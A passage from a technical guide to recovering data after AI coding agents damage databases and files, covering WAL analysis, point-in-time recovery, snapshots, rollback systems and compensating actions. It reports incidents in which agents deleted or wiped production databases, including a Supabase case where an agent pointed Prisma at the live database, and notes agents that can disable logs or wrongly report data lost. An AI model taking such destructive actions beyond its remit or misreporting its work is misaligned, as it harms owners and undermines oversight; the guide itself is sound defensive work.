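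| Database | Which rows they deleted | Recovered after later activity, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Scattered | 1,000 |
| Oracle | Adjacent | 8 |
| SQL Server | Scattered | 394 |
| SQL Server | Adjacent | 12 |
| PostgreSQL | Scattered | 16 |
| PostgreSQL | Adjacent | 854 |

Immediately after the deletion, all 1,000 rows were recoverable in every case. Wagner and colleagues summarise later recovery as 40% to 100% of the rows, which roughly matches their results for scattered rows in Oracle and SQL Server. They consider scattered deletions more typical of daily use. But an agent that empties a table deletes adjacent rows, and in those two systems new data replaced nearly all the adjacent rows that had been deleted.

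PostgreSQL shows the opposite pattern. When it tidies a page that still has live rows, it moves them together and overwrites the dead ones, but if every row is dead, it has nothing to move and the old bytes stay where they are. That is encouraging for the `executives` table. However, a vacuum can also shorten an emptied table's file, as in the shop example, and the bytes may then end up in free disk space, where any program can overwrite them.

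Mistaken updates are harder to reverse this way. When the researchers updated 1,000 scattered rows in PostgreSQL, they could recover only 137 of the old versions. When the rows were adjacent, they recovered only one.

A carved row that looks deleted may not be a record that anyone deleted. In another test, the researchers inserted 1,000 rows into Oracle and cancelled the transaction. All 1,000 were still on the disk, marked as deleted, although they had never been committed to the table. An old version left behind by an update can also look exactly like a deleted row. Someone who carved Lemkin's database could therefore have found people the agent had invented and discarded, and would have needed the log to tell them apart from the real contacts.

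### Checking a log against storage

An agent with administrator rights can turn off statement logging or edit a log file, whether or not it means to hide anything. In *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches*, Wagner, Rasin and colleagues looked for missing log entries by comparing rows carved from storage with the audit log, a list of the SQL commands users have run. Any deleted row that doesn't match a logged DELETE suggests a missing entry.

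In a test on a MySQL table of 100,000 rows, researchers deleted two rows with one command and removed that command from the log. They then deleted ten more rows with a command that stayed in the log. A tool that compares deleted rows with the log recovered all 12 rows but flagged only one of the two unlogged deletions. The other row also matched the logged command's condition, so the tool attributed its deletion to that command. A single unexplained row shows that the log is incomplete, but the number of unexplained rows can understate the number of unlogged deletions.

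The researchers then overwrote the flagged row. Part of it survived in the table's indexes, which are sorted lists of values that speed up searches, and the tool still detected the deletion. Indexes often keep old values longer than tables do, but they cover only some columns, so a customer's number might survive without the address.

Nissan and Wagner (2026), in *RADAR*, extended this approach to ten NoSQL databases, which store data in forms other than conventional tables. In two of these databases, they started with 30,000 customer records and deleted 21 with logging on and 10 with logging off. Their program matched all 21 logged deletions to the log and flagged the 10 unlogged ones. It also found all 10 unlogged deletions in two databases that use copy-on-write.

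That success depended on the old bytes still being there. In separate runs, the researchers made unlogged changes and then ran a maintenance command that compacts the database, which left the program only the surviving records to examine. It still flagged a new record and an altered one that the log didn't account for, but it misclassified the altered record as new. If a record had been deleted, the program would have had nothing left of it to examine.

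Nissan and Wagner chose not to rely on write-ahead logs, partly because they are optional in some NoSQL systems and easy to suppress. They are better evidence in PostgreSQL and similar databases. Wagner and colleagues note that users can't normally disable or easily edit them, although an administrator can switch to a new log file and delete the old one. None of this research identifies who made a change. The 2017 experiments assumed a dishonest administrator, whereas an agent's accidental deletion usually leaves the logs intact.

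However, people can delete a write-ahead log by accident. PostgreSQL used to keep its log in a folder called `pg_xlog`, and people short of disk space sometimes deleted the contents because they looked like ordinary logs. The developers renamed the folder `pg_wal` in version 10. An agent asked to free up space could make the same mistake, which can leave the database unable to start.

### Copying the files before a restart

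PostgreSQL divides the write-ahead log into 16-megabyte files. It renames old files to reuse them, and their old contents stay until the server writes over them. According to interdb.jp's *WAL Segment Files Management*, the default settings target between 5 and 64 files, or 80 megabytes to 1 gigabyte.

The busier the database, the less time an investigator has before it reuses its log files. In *pg_wal lifecycle*, Luca posted figures from a server with 273 megabytes of log, or about 17 files. A single checkpoint marked 13 of them for reuse, and the server was set to make a checkpoint at least every five minutes. The file recording a deletion could therefore be marked for reuse within about ten minutes. A small shop might take weeks to fill one file, so its log could still cover a deletion from last month. Owners who archive each log file before reuse don't face this limit, and they can also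 use the archive for point-in-time recovery.

Restarting the server, a natural response when an application suddenly finds no data, can destroy evidence. A normal shutdown makes a checkpoint, which can release log files for reuse. When the server starts again, automatic vacuuming resumes and may remove the dead rows.

A restart also clears the database's memory. *MemTraceDB* (2025), a paper on reconstructing MySQL users' activity from memory, cites earlier work which found that full table scans, index lookups and joins each left a recognisable pattern there. Such patterns can reveal queries missing from the logs. Few shop owners will capture the server's memory, but those who do need to capture it before restarting anything.

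The safest first step is to stop the agent and the application from writing, then copy the whole data directory, which contains the tables, the catalog and the log. If the disk supports snapshots, one snapshot can capture the whole directory at the same moment. Otherwise, the administrator can stop PostgreSQL in its "immediate" mode, which skips the final checkpoint, and copy the files before starting it again. The copied tables may lack some recent changes, but PostgreSQL can recover them from the log.

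The investigator should then work on a second copy and leave the first untouched. Using a copy also avoids the wrong results that `pg_waldump` can give while the server is running. Customers of managed database services usually can't reach the data directory, so they have to rely on the provider's backups and snapshots.

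## Point-in-time recovery: rebuilding the database as it was before the damage

The log entries for a deletion often lack the deleted rows, but an older copy of the database still has them. Point-in-time recovery combines the two:

S(T) = B + L(t₀, T)

S(T) is the state of the database at time T, B is a base backup started at time t₀, and L(t₀, T) is every change in the write-ahead log from t₀ to T. The plus sign stands for replaying those changes in order, as the database does after a crash.

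A base backup is a copy of the database's files. Copying can take hours while customers keep using the database, so the first files copied may not match the last. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains that replaying the log corrects these mismatches, as long as T is later than the end of the backup. An export made with `pg_dump`, which saves the tables' contents rather than the files, can't serve as B because it lacks information the replay needs.

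### Base backup, archive and target

The owner has to set up the archive of log files before any damage occurs. The server then runs a command the owner chose on each completed log file, typically to copy it to another machine, and reuses the file only after the command reports success.

An administrator restores the base backup, points PostgreSQL to the archive and sets a recovery target, the point where the replay should stop. The target can be a clock time, a transaction number, an LSN or a named marker that someone added to the log earlier. Another setting determines whether the replay stops just before or just after the target. The default is just after, so an administrator who enters the number of the agent's transaction and changes nothing else will replay the deletion too.

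PostgreSQL's documentation calls only times and named markers "very usable" as recovery targets, on the grounds that no tool can accurately identify the right transaction. That advice seems out of date, since Fercot (2023), in *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets*, recommends finding the target transaction with `pg_waldump`. But transactions are numbered in the order they start, and PostgreSQL recovers those that committed before the target, so a transaction with a lower number that committed later will be missing.

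When the replay reaches the target, PostgreSQL pauses by default so that the administrator can check the database by querying it. The administrator can set a later target and continue if the first was too early, but has to start again from the base backup if it was too late.

Once the administrator accepts the result, the server starts a new timeline, a separate branch of the log with its own number in the file names. PostgreSQL's documentation gives the example of someone who drops a table at 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, restores the database to 5:14, and later wants Wednesday morning's data. The new log files don't overwrite the old ones, so that data is still recoverable. Pigsty's *How PITR Works* points out that the administrator can also try again if the first target was wrong.

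### A worked example

Suppose the shop from the earlier example archives its log. This time, the agent's DELETE has a condition, but it matches 900 real customers as well as the 14 test entries. The agent then makes two more changes before the owner notices.

| Time | Event | Transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00–02:10 | The server takes a base backup | |
| 14:32:07 | The agent deletes 914 of the 12,000 rows | 88120 |
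| 14:33:15 | The agent strips the country code from 300 phone numbers | 88124 |
| 14:35:02 | The agent adds 2 invented customers to test a form | 88131 |
| 14:40–15:05 | 3 people sign up, 5 customers change their address and 1 closes an account | Nine others |
| 15:10 | The owner stops the agent and the website | |

The simplest target is 14:32:06, one second before the deletion. PostgreSQL starts from the 02:00 backup and replays about twelve and a half hours of changes. However, this target leaves out anything a customer saved in the last second before the deletion. Stopping just before transaction 88120 commits avoids that loss:

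```
restore_command = 'cp "/archive/%f" "%p"'
recovery_target_xid = '88120'
recovery_target_inclusive = off
recovery_target_action = pause
```

The owner should restore to a separate machine. Point-in-time recovery always rewinds everything on the server, so restoring over the live database would also undo the afternoon's orders. Some cloud providers restore separately by default. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes how a restore creates a second database while the original keeps running. The customer can then switch the app to the restored database or copy the missing rows back into the live one.

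Switching would be a mistake. The shop would lose three sign-ups and five new addresses, and the account that a customer had closed would come back. The owner needs to compare the two databases first.

The restored copy has 12,000 customers and the live table has 11,090. The difference of 910 is not the number of rows the agent deleted, because later sign-ups and a closed account also affect it. Matching the rows by customer number gives a more useful comparison:

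| Difference | Rows | Agent's changes | Customers' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (only in the copy) | 915 | 914, including the 14 test entries | 1 closed account |
| Altered (in both, with different values) | 304 | 300 phone numbers | 5 addresses |
| Added (only in the live table) | 5 | 2 invented customers | 3 sign-ups |

One customer whose phone number the agent changed also changed address, which is why there are 304 altered rows instead of 305.

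### Separating the agent's changes from the customers'

The comparison produces only the first two columns of that table. A closed account and a wrongly deleted one look the same because both are in the copy and missing from the live table. The invented customers may look as genuine as the people who signed up.

Transaction numbers can help the owner distinguish much of the remaining damage from legitimate changes. Adding `xmin` to a query shows the number of the transaction that wrote each row's current version. The two invented customers have transaction number 88131, while the three sign-ups have other numbers. Of the 300 rows with damaged phone numbers, 299 have transaction number 88124. The remaining row has a later one because the customer changed address after the agent's edit. Searching only for 88124 would miss that row's damaged phone number, and restoring the whole row would lose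 the new address, so the owner has to compare it column by column.

Deleted rows are harder to trace to a transaction because the live table no longer returns them or their transaction numbers. The owner can trace them by decoding the log or by running a second recovery. In the second recovery, the owner stops the replay just before transaction 88120 commits, saves the table's contents, and then continues the replay until just after the commit. The two states differ only by what that transaction did, so comparing them identifies the 914 deleted rows. The owner can repeat this for the agent's other two transactions.

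The owner still has to match the numbers to the agent through its tool-call log, as in the earlier examples. The numbers also don't show whether one person's change was a reaction to another's. If a customer found their account missing at 14:45 and signed up again, the new row is legitimate, but restoring the old one would give them two accounts. The owner would have to look for repeated email addresses.

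After these checks, the owner can put back the 900 customers, correct the 300 phone numbers and remove the two invented customers. The test entries stay deleted, as the owner originally asked.

### How Neon branches at a past LSN

Copying a base backup and replaying half a day of changes can take a long time for a large database. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, avoids most of this work by keeping old versions of pages in its storage system. When a customer chooses a time, Neon converts it to a log sequence number (LSN) and creates a branch from that point without copying the data.

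Every request to read a page from Neon's storage includes an LSN, and the storage system returns the page as it stood at that position. Suppose a page changed at positions 100, 250 and 400, and the change at 400 was the agent's deletion. A branch created at 399 gets the version from 250, while the live database still gets the version from 400. The storage system applies the same equation as before, but to one page at a time and only when someone reads it.

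A new branch stores no data of its own at first. Neon explains that the storage system keeps the branch's changes separately and fetches unchanged pages from its parent. Neon's *The lakebase architecture*, updated in November 2026, still describes branching and point-in-time restores as metadata changes. An owner can therefore open a branch from just before the deletion and compare it with the live database within moments.

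Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots* describes a restore that also preserves the damaged state. Neon moves the app's connection to a new branch and adds "(old)" to the previous branch's name. The guide recommends deleting the old branch after checking the restore, to save storage. After an agent's mistake, the old branch is worth keeping until it has been compared with the restored one, because it holds both the damage and any good changes made since.

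The same guide warns that connections made before the restore finishes may reach the old database. An agent that checks too early could find the data still missing and wrongly report that the restore failed.

### Replit's current recovery rules

Replit now has different recovery methods for development and production data. It turns on point-in-time recovery when it creates a production database, and the owner can restore to any second in the retention window, which is 7 days by default. Every plan allows a window of 6 hours to 7 days, or none, and the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans also allow 28 days. An older version of Replit's *Data recovery* page listed 28 days for Pro and Teams, so a customer who remembers that figure should check the setting.

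Rolling back to an agent checkpoint now restores the code and the development database but leaves production data unchanged. Lemkin recovered his contacts with a rollback in 2025, when his app had a single database for everything.

Replit also warns that restoring the production database leaves the code unchanged. If an agent renamed a column at 14:30 and updated the code to match, restoring the database to 14:29 would bring back the old column name, and the new code's queries would fail. To return both to the same moment, the owner has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

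The owner can look at the earlier data before restoring anything. Replit offers a read-only view of the production database at a chosen time, so the owner can check an agent's claim that the data is gone for good. Changing the database's credentials is a sensible response to an agent that has misused them, but it is best to look at the data first, because history from before the change may no longer be viewable.

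A restore replaces the live data, and Replit says the owner can then restore to an earlier time but not a later one. An owner who picks 14:29 when the deletion happened at 14:32 could therefore lose three minutes of good changes. The restore times are in the owner's local time zone, but server logs often use UTC, so it is easy to choose the wrong hour.

Replit also offers daily backups on its paid plans and keeps them for 7 to 28 days. It skips them while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access, so a missing backup doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong.

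### Gaps, expired history and untested backups

Recovery needs an unbroken sequence of log files from the start of the base backup. If the file covering 11:00 to 11:20 is missing, PostgreSQL can't skip it, so a backup from 02:00 can only restore the shop's database to its state at 11:00. When the log ends before the chosen target, the server shuts down with an error, so the administrator won't mistake an incomplete recovery for a complete one. But if the administrator sets no target, PostgreSQL replays whatever it can find and then opens the database normally.

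A faulty archive command can create a gap that nobody notices, because PostgreSQL treats a file as archived once the command reports success, even if the command didn't save anything.

The archive can also lag behind the live database, since PostgreSQL archives only completed log files. Until the current file is full, the latest changes exist only on the database server. PostgreSQL's documentation suggests forcing a new file every minute or so. It also advises saving any unarchived log files before a restore. If the agent has destroyed the whole server, those files may be lost too.

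On Replit, extending the retention window after an incident doesn't help, because expired history can't be recreated. Turning on recovery after the incident doesn't help either. On Railway, for example, the window begins with the first base backup taken after the customer enables the feature, and it eventually covers about four weeks.

Railway calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified". It recommends practising the restore on a scratch database, comparing the number of rows in each table with production, and checking some recent records by eye. The owner should also note how long the restore took and how old the data was, because these show how long the app would be down and how much recent work would be missing. An agent could not know either without such a test.

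### The Supabase and Prisma incident

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost the contents of a live database on Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL. The developer had given Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, direct access to the database to fix problems in a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the opening of the developer's Reddit post, in which the developer complains that the agent "wiped my entire database" within ten minutes and that weaker models had never done so.

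The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which works out how a database's structure should change. For this, Prisma needed a shadow database, a disposable database where it could replay the project's migrations (the stored commands that build its tables). The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Madden works for Prisma and was promoting version 8, which no longer uses a shadow database.

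Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the agent first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools as well as users, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared altogether because the project's outdated migrations didn't include them.

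Those two missing tables support the agent's confession. A DELETE or TRUNCATE would have left them in place but empty, whereas replaying old migrations would produce this pattern. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes another case in which the pattern of damage pointed to the cause, there a Prisma command. A search for stored credentials then led to a forgotten folder where an AI agent had been working with full access to production.

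An intact table structure can also hide data loss. In yousefnijim's *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, a Railway customer who had made the same shadow-database mistake found all 37 tables correctly structured but empty. An agent that checked only the list of tables would have reported no problem.

The time of the first error can also be misleading. Another Railway customer, in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), asked for the database as it was before 02:12 UTC on 7 May, when a migration failed. The migration failed because the tables were already gone, so a restore to 02:11 could have produced the same empty database. The customer needed the time of the earlier command. The customer also saw no backups listed, so even the right time might not have helped.

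The developer in the Supabase case had backups, but Antipov reports that they saved only part of the data. According to the AI Incident Database, most of the content "was later recovered or rebuilt", but the entry doesn't specify how much was recovered and how much was rebuilt. The difference matters because a developer can rewrite descriptions of software tools from other sources, but probably can't do the same for users' reviews. A base backup and a complete log up to the moment before the command would have brought back all 22 tables, including the two that the migrations had left out.

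## Snapshots, agent checkpoints and actions they cannot reverse

Point-in-time recovery rebuilds only the database, but an agent working on an app also changes code, settings and uploaded files. A disk snapshot can preserve all of these as they were at one moment. Taking one is usually quick because the storage system copies very little data.

### How copy-on-write works

Replit's snapshot engine, which the company described in December 2025, divides a project's virtual disk into 16 MiB blocks and never alters a block after writing it. A manifest lists which block belongs at each position on the disk. To take a snapshot, the engine copies only the manifest.

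Suppose the shop's disk has only four blocks, with the customer table in block C and the write-ahead log in block D. The owner takes a snapshot at 14:30, and the agent empties the table at 14:32:

```
                      Position 1   Position 2   Position 3   Position 4
Snapshot from 14:30       A            B            C            D
Live disk at 14:30        A            B            C            D
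Live disk at 14:40        A            B            C2           D2
```

By 14:40, PostgreSQL has changed the table's pages and added entries to the log. The engine has stored the results in two new blocks, C2 and D2, and the live manifest now points to them. Blocks C and D still have their old contents, so the engine can roll back by replacing the live manifest with a copy of the snapshot's. The two versions of the disk take up six blocks, or 96 MiB, whereas two full copies would need 128 MiB.

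A 10 GiB disk has only 640 blocks of this size, which keeps the manifest short. But each block can hold 2,048 database pages, and changing one page can mean storing a whole new block.

Storage systems can also use layers. Vitastor (2023) describes a design in which the old disk image becomes the snapshot and the system puts a new, empty image on top. The system writes new data to the new image and reads anything missing there from the old one. In the copy-on-write design, the system instead counts the references to each block and can discard a block only when nothing refers to it. Deleting a large file therefore frees no space while a snapshot still includes it, so an agent trying to free up space might delete the snapshots as well.

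### Backups and consistent snapshots

The snapshot and the live disk share blocks A and B, so a hardware fault that ruins block A ruins it in both. A backup avoids this by keeping its own copy of every block elsewhere. Some cloud providers also delete a disk's snapshots when they delete the disk.

On XFS, ZFS, Btrfs and Apple's APFS, a copied file can share blocks with the original until either file changes, according to *Efficient Snapshot*, part of the guide to Metall, a library for saving program data. An agent that copies a file before a risky edit can still undo the edit, but such a copy may not help if the disk fails.

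Many disk snapshots are crash-consistent, which means they preserve what was on the disk at one instant, as if the power had failed. PostgreSQL can recover from such a snapshot as it would after a crash, but only if the tables and the log come from the same instant. If the tables and log are on separate disks and the log's snapshot is five seconds older, a table page may contain a change that the log lacks, which breaks the write-ahead rule.

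A crash-consistent snapshot also misses data that programs haven't yet saved to disk, though coordinating the snapshot with those programs reduces the problem. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for the agent's running commands to finish, blocks new ones and freezes its processes. The system then saves the files, the processes' memory and its position in the list of requests to outside services. If any part fails, it doesn't treat the result as a valid restore point.

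Coordinated snapshots don't guarantee a working app. If the agent renames a database column in one command and updates the code in the next, a snapshot taken between the two preserves a broken version. Replit makes this less likely by saving a checkpoint when the agent finishes a feature.

### What comparing two snapshots reveals

An investigator who has snapshots from before and after the damage can measure it without relying on the agent's account. Comparing the snapshots' manifests is a quick way to find the blocks that differ. In the example, only positions 3 and 4 changed, so the investigator can ignore half the disk. But a block comparison does not show whether the agent deleted one row or 12,000.

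For more detail, the investigator can compare the files in the two snapshots to see what the agent or anyone else added, removed or changed, and the contents before and after. The investigator can also start PostgreSQL on a copy of each snapshot and compare the customer records row by row.

The comparison misses any change that was undone between the snapshots. Suppose the agent writes a script, `cleanup.py`, at 14:31, runs it at 14:32 and deletes it at 14:33. Neither the 14:30 snapshot nor the 14:40 one contains the script, so comparing them shows that the customers are gone but not what removed them. An agent could also switch off a nightly backup at 14:31 and switch it back on at 14:39, and the settings file's contents would be the same in both snapshots.

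More frequent snapshots narrow the gap. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's working folder before and after every model call and tool call. Each log entry identifies both versions, so an investigator can trace a change to a single command if nothing else was writing to the folder. If a single command creates a file and then deletes it, neither version contains the file. AgentRewind also deliberately leaves out some files, such as those containing passwords, and doesn't save empty folders or most permission settings.

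### Files and databases in one history

For Lemkin's rollback in July 2025, Replit relied on Neon's history for the database and its own for the code. The engine Replit described in December 2025 versions files and databases by the same mechanism, which makes it easier to return both to the same moment. A rollback still does not change the production database.

Replit explained in an earlier post that it chose the btrfs file system in 2018, when each project had a 1 GiB limit, partly for its copy-on-write snapshots.

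Copying a manifest also takes few resources and creates a fork, a second version of the disk that an agent can change independently. Tiger Data, a database company with a similar storage system, argues that agents need forks to experiment safely. The company has a product to sell, but its reasoning is sound. If an agent empties a table in a fork, the original is intact and the owner can discard the fork. The owner only needs to check the result before making it live.

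### Restoring running programs

Research on agents has mostly neglected rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 had a rollback mechanism. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

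Ding and colleagues treat these counts as estimates for their own collection, not for the whole field. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the low count is probably not due to overlooking the subject. However, the collection is mostly about agents' memory, so it doesn't show how many commercial agents can undo changes to files or databases.

Restoring a disk snapshot leaves running programs as they are. If the shop's website keeps a list of products in memory and the owner restores older files, the website may continue to use the newer list and even write it back to the disk. If the owner restores only the programs, their memory will be older than the files on the disk.

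DeltaBox (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files together with its running programs. It runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. To save the files, it freezes the current file layer and adds an empty one on top. To save the programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the running process, which initially shares its memory with the original. To roll back, it restores the files before resuming the process, so the process never runs with the wrong files.

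DeltaBox saves and restores states quickly because agents usually change little at each step. In tests, agents searched for ways to repair software, repeatedly returning to earlier states to try something else. An average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory. DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, while the agent was already waiting for its model, and an average of 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. The existing sandbox systems E2B and CubeSandbox took about a second to save and roughly half a second to restore.

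DeltaBox's speed makes it practical to save a state after every action, which limits how much good work a rollback discards. This matters more than the time saved in recovering from a single accident, when an owner would hardly notice a half-second delay. DeltaBox can't undo changes in services outside the sandbox.

### Rewinding the agent's context

After a rollback, the agent's context may describe changes that no longer exist, so AgentRewind restores the context along with the working folder. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong, which AgentRewind adds to the restored context. AgentRewind takes the earlier tool results from its log instead of running the commands again, so it won't repeat a payment made before the checkpoint.

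Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task had a hidden list of checks, and after each attempt the agent learned only which check had failed first. A run counted as a failure if the agent failed the same check five times in a row. The table shows how often agents using two OpenAI models passed every check, averaged over three runs.

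| Approach | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart from the original files with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

When the researchers rewound the GPT-5.4 agent's context but left the files changed, it completed only 43.9% of tasks, far fewer than when it carried on without rewinding. An agent in this position works from an outdated description of the files. When the researchers rewound the files but not the context, the agent completed 65.9% of tasks.

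In one task, an agent had to repair a software library while preserving six deliberately malformed test files. It ran a program in the wrong mode, which overwrote all six with valid files. When the agent carried on without AgentRewind, it created new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. AgentRewind restored the original files without losing the finished repairs, and the agent then completed the task. Replacement data can pass every functional test and still differ from the original, so a recovery check should also compare contents.

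The improvement was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also gave agents another chance at 50 runs that had already failed. With AgentRewind, 30% of these runs succeeded, compared with 8% when agents carried on from the same point.

Rewinding can't correct a mistake already in the agent's instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs. An AI model classified 35 of them as failures that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have fixed. It classified another 56 as faults in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, which the restored agent would have repeated. The researchers didn't rerun the agents to test these classifications.

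Notes that an agent wrote before a rollback can also mislead it. If it noted that the `customers` table is empty and the owner then restores the table, the agent could rely on the old note and tell the owner that the data is still missing. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent keep general lessons but treat observations that depended on undone actions as historical evidence that it must check again. This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

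A rollback on Replit also discards the conversation, which contains the agent's account of what happened. An investigator should save the conversation and a snapshot of the damaged state before rolling back.

### Compensating actions

An owner usually can't roll back a service that belongs to another company. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as deleting a calendar entry that the agent added by mistake.

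Planarian automates this for databases that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and outside services. A program between the agent and the database intercepts each request. Suppose the agent asks to lower the price of a mug from $12 to $10:

1. The program saves the row with the old price.
2. It runs the agent's command.
3. It records which row changed. The database commits these three steps as one transaction, so the price can't change without a saved copy.
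4. It adds the compensating action, which sets the price back to $12, to an undo log.

If the agent then lowers the price to $8, the undo log gets a second entry that sets it back to $10. During a rollback, Planarian applies the entries in reverse order, so the price returns first to $10 and then to $12. Applying them in the original order would leave the mug at $10. Planarian also restores deleted rows from their saved copies and deletes the added rows it recorded.

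Planarian rejects any request it can't compensate for. It also assumes nobody else is changing the same data. That wouldn't be true of the shop, where restoring a saved row could overwrite a customer's later correction.

Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian adds by recording agents' requests in 50 database tasks and replaying them with and without it. Saving the state after every request and rolling back the sandbox and database added 3% to the total time. On nine system administration tasks, Planarian added 1%, while a simpler method that saved everything each time added 20%. These tests measured time, so they don't show how often Planarian would recover a business's data after a real accident.

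Guo and colleagues also report that Planarian improved task quality by up to 15 times. The largest gain was in the video game Mario, where the agent could return to an earlier point after its character died. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, scores were only 1.4 times as high as without Planarian. Rollback doesn't explain the whole improvement, because taking snapshots without allowing rollbacks also raised scores, possibly by changing the games' timing.

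### Refunds, emails and restored access

Planarian can restore the exact old price in a database, but many compensating actions leave the world different from before. If the agent charges a customer $80 by mistake, a refund returns the money, but the customer was $80 short for several days and may have missed another payment. The shop may also lose the processing fee. The customer's statement now shows a charge and a refund, but someone who compares only the balances before and after could miss the incident.

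A follow-up email can't undo the first, which the recipient may already have read, forwarded or acted on. Wang and colleagues write that "a sent message stays sent" and that a compensating action can itself fail, as a refund would if the customer had closed the account. If an agent publishes a password, changing the password prevents further use but doesn't undo anything a stranger has already done with it.

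Restoring a snapshot can make effects outside the database harder to deal with, because it can erase the database's record of them. Suppose the agent charges 40 customers at 14:45 and marks their orders as paid, and the owner then restores the database to 14:30. The payment company still has the 40 payments, but the shop's database now lists the orders as unpaid. An agent that finds these orders could charge the customers again. Wang and colleagues cite security research in which rolling back an agent caused a double payment in this way.

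Restoring a snapshot can also bring back access that the owner has revoked. If the shop stores its access keys in the database and the owner revokes the agent's key at 15:10, restoring the 14:30 snapshot makes the key valid again. Before letting the agent resume, the owner should revoke the key again and use the tool-call log to list every request to an outside service since the snapshot. The owner can then check the payment company's records to confirm which charges went through.

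It is safer to delay outside effects until someone has checked them. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that holds outgoing actions in a queue and checks them before release. An owner who discovers a mistake while an email is still in the queue can delete the email.

### Retrying after a lost response

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action needs reversing. If an agent asks a payment company to charge a customer and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost. The agent's tool-call log looks the same in both cases.

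An agent that simply retries may charge the customer twice. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks of this problem. In UndoBench, simple retries after a lost reply duplicated the external action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, when a request was still in progress or had arrived twice, leading models duplicated it in 56% to 74% of cases.

Many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that marks a retry as the same request so that the service won't carry it out twice. In LIMBO, adding a key to every request that changed data reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. However, an agent's model writes each retry afresh and may change the wording or amount of a payment request. If the software calculates the key from the request's contents, the changed retry gets a new key and the service treats it as a new payment. The scaffolding can avoid this by creating one key for the intended payment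 and reusing it for every attempt.

Without a key, the agent should look up the payment before trying again. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the outcome marked as uncertain until the service provides evidence. If the payment company's records show the charge, the agent can report success, and if they show that it failed, a retry is safe. An empty list doesn't immediately rule out a charge, because the payment may still be in progress.

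## Deleted files when there is no snapshot

Without a snapshot or a backup, an owner may still be able to recover deleted files from what the file system leaves on the disk. Deleting a file mostly removes the information needed to find it, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. How long they last depends on the file system and, even more, on the type of disk.

### What deletion changes

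Suppose the shop's agent deletes `mug.jpg`, a 3 MiB product photo, from a Windows computer. Windows normally uses the NTFS file system, which divides the disk into clusters, usually of 4,096 bytes, so the photo fills 768 of them. NTFS keeps a record of each file in its Master File Table, including the file's name, size, dates and list of clusters. To delete the photo, NTFS removes its name from the folder, marks its record as free, and marks the 768 clusters as free in a map of the disk, but it doesn't overwrite the image data.

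Recovery software can read the freed record, which usually still contains the file's name and list of clusters, and copy those clusters to another disk. This works until NTFS reuses the record for a new file or writes new data to the clusters. NTFS stores the contents of very small files, up to roughly 700 bytes, in the record itself, so the record alone is enough to recover them.

Many Linux systems use ext4, which keeps file names in directories and most other details in a separate structure called an inode. When ext4 deletes a file, it also clears the inode's list of blocks, the ext4 equivalent of clusters. The photo may still be intact on the disk, but the inode no longer gives its location. Unlike the NTFS record, the inode stores the time of deletion.

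If an agent deletes a file that a program has open, ext4 removes the name immediately but keeps the contents until the program closes the file. Some of PostgreSQL's data files may therefore be recoverable if the agent deleted them while the server was running. An administrator can copy the files that are still open through `/proc`, where Linux lists each program's open files, but restarting the server first would destroy them.

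The Windows Recycle Bin rarely helps after an agent's mistake. It keeps files that people delete through the desktop interface, but agents usually delete from the command line, which bypasses it.

### Journals for crashes and journals of changes

A power cut halfway through a deletion could leave clusters that belong to no file but that the free-space map still marks as occupied. NTFS and ext4 prevent this with a journal, which works much like a database's write-ahead log. The journal holds recent changes to names, file records and the free-space map, but by default not the contents of files.

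The ext4 journal stores copies of whole blocks of this information, so it may include the photo's inode as it was before the deletion, with the list of blocks intact. Some recovery tools search the journal for these older inodes, but the journal has a fixed size, and ext4 continually overwrites old entries with new ones.

NTFS has a second journal, called the change journal or USN journal, which helps backup and search programs find changed files without scanning the whole disk. Each entry contains a file's name, the time, the kind of change, and numbers that identify the file and its folder. An entry for `mug.jpg` could show that the photo was deleted at 14:32, but it wouldn't contain any of the image or identify the user or program that deleted it. Linux's audit system can log the user and program, if an administrator has set it up in advance.

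| Record | What it can establish | What it lacks | How long it lasts |
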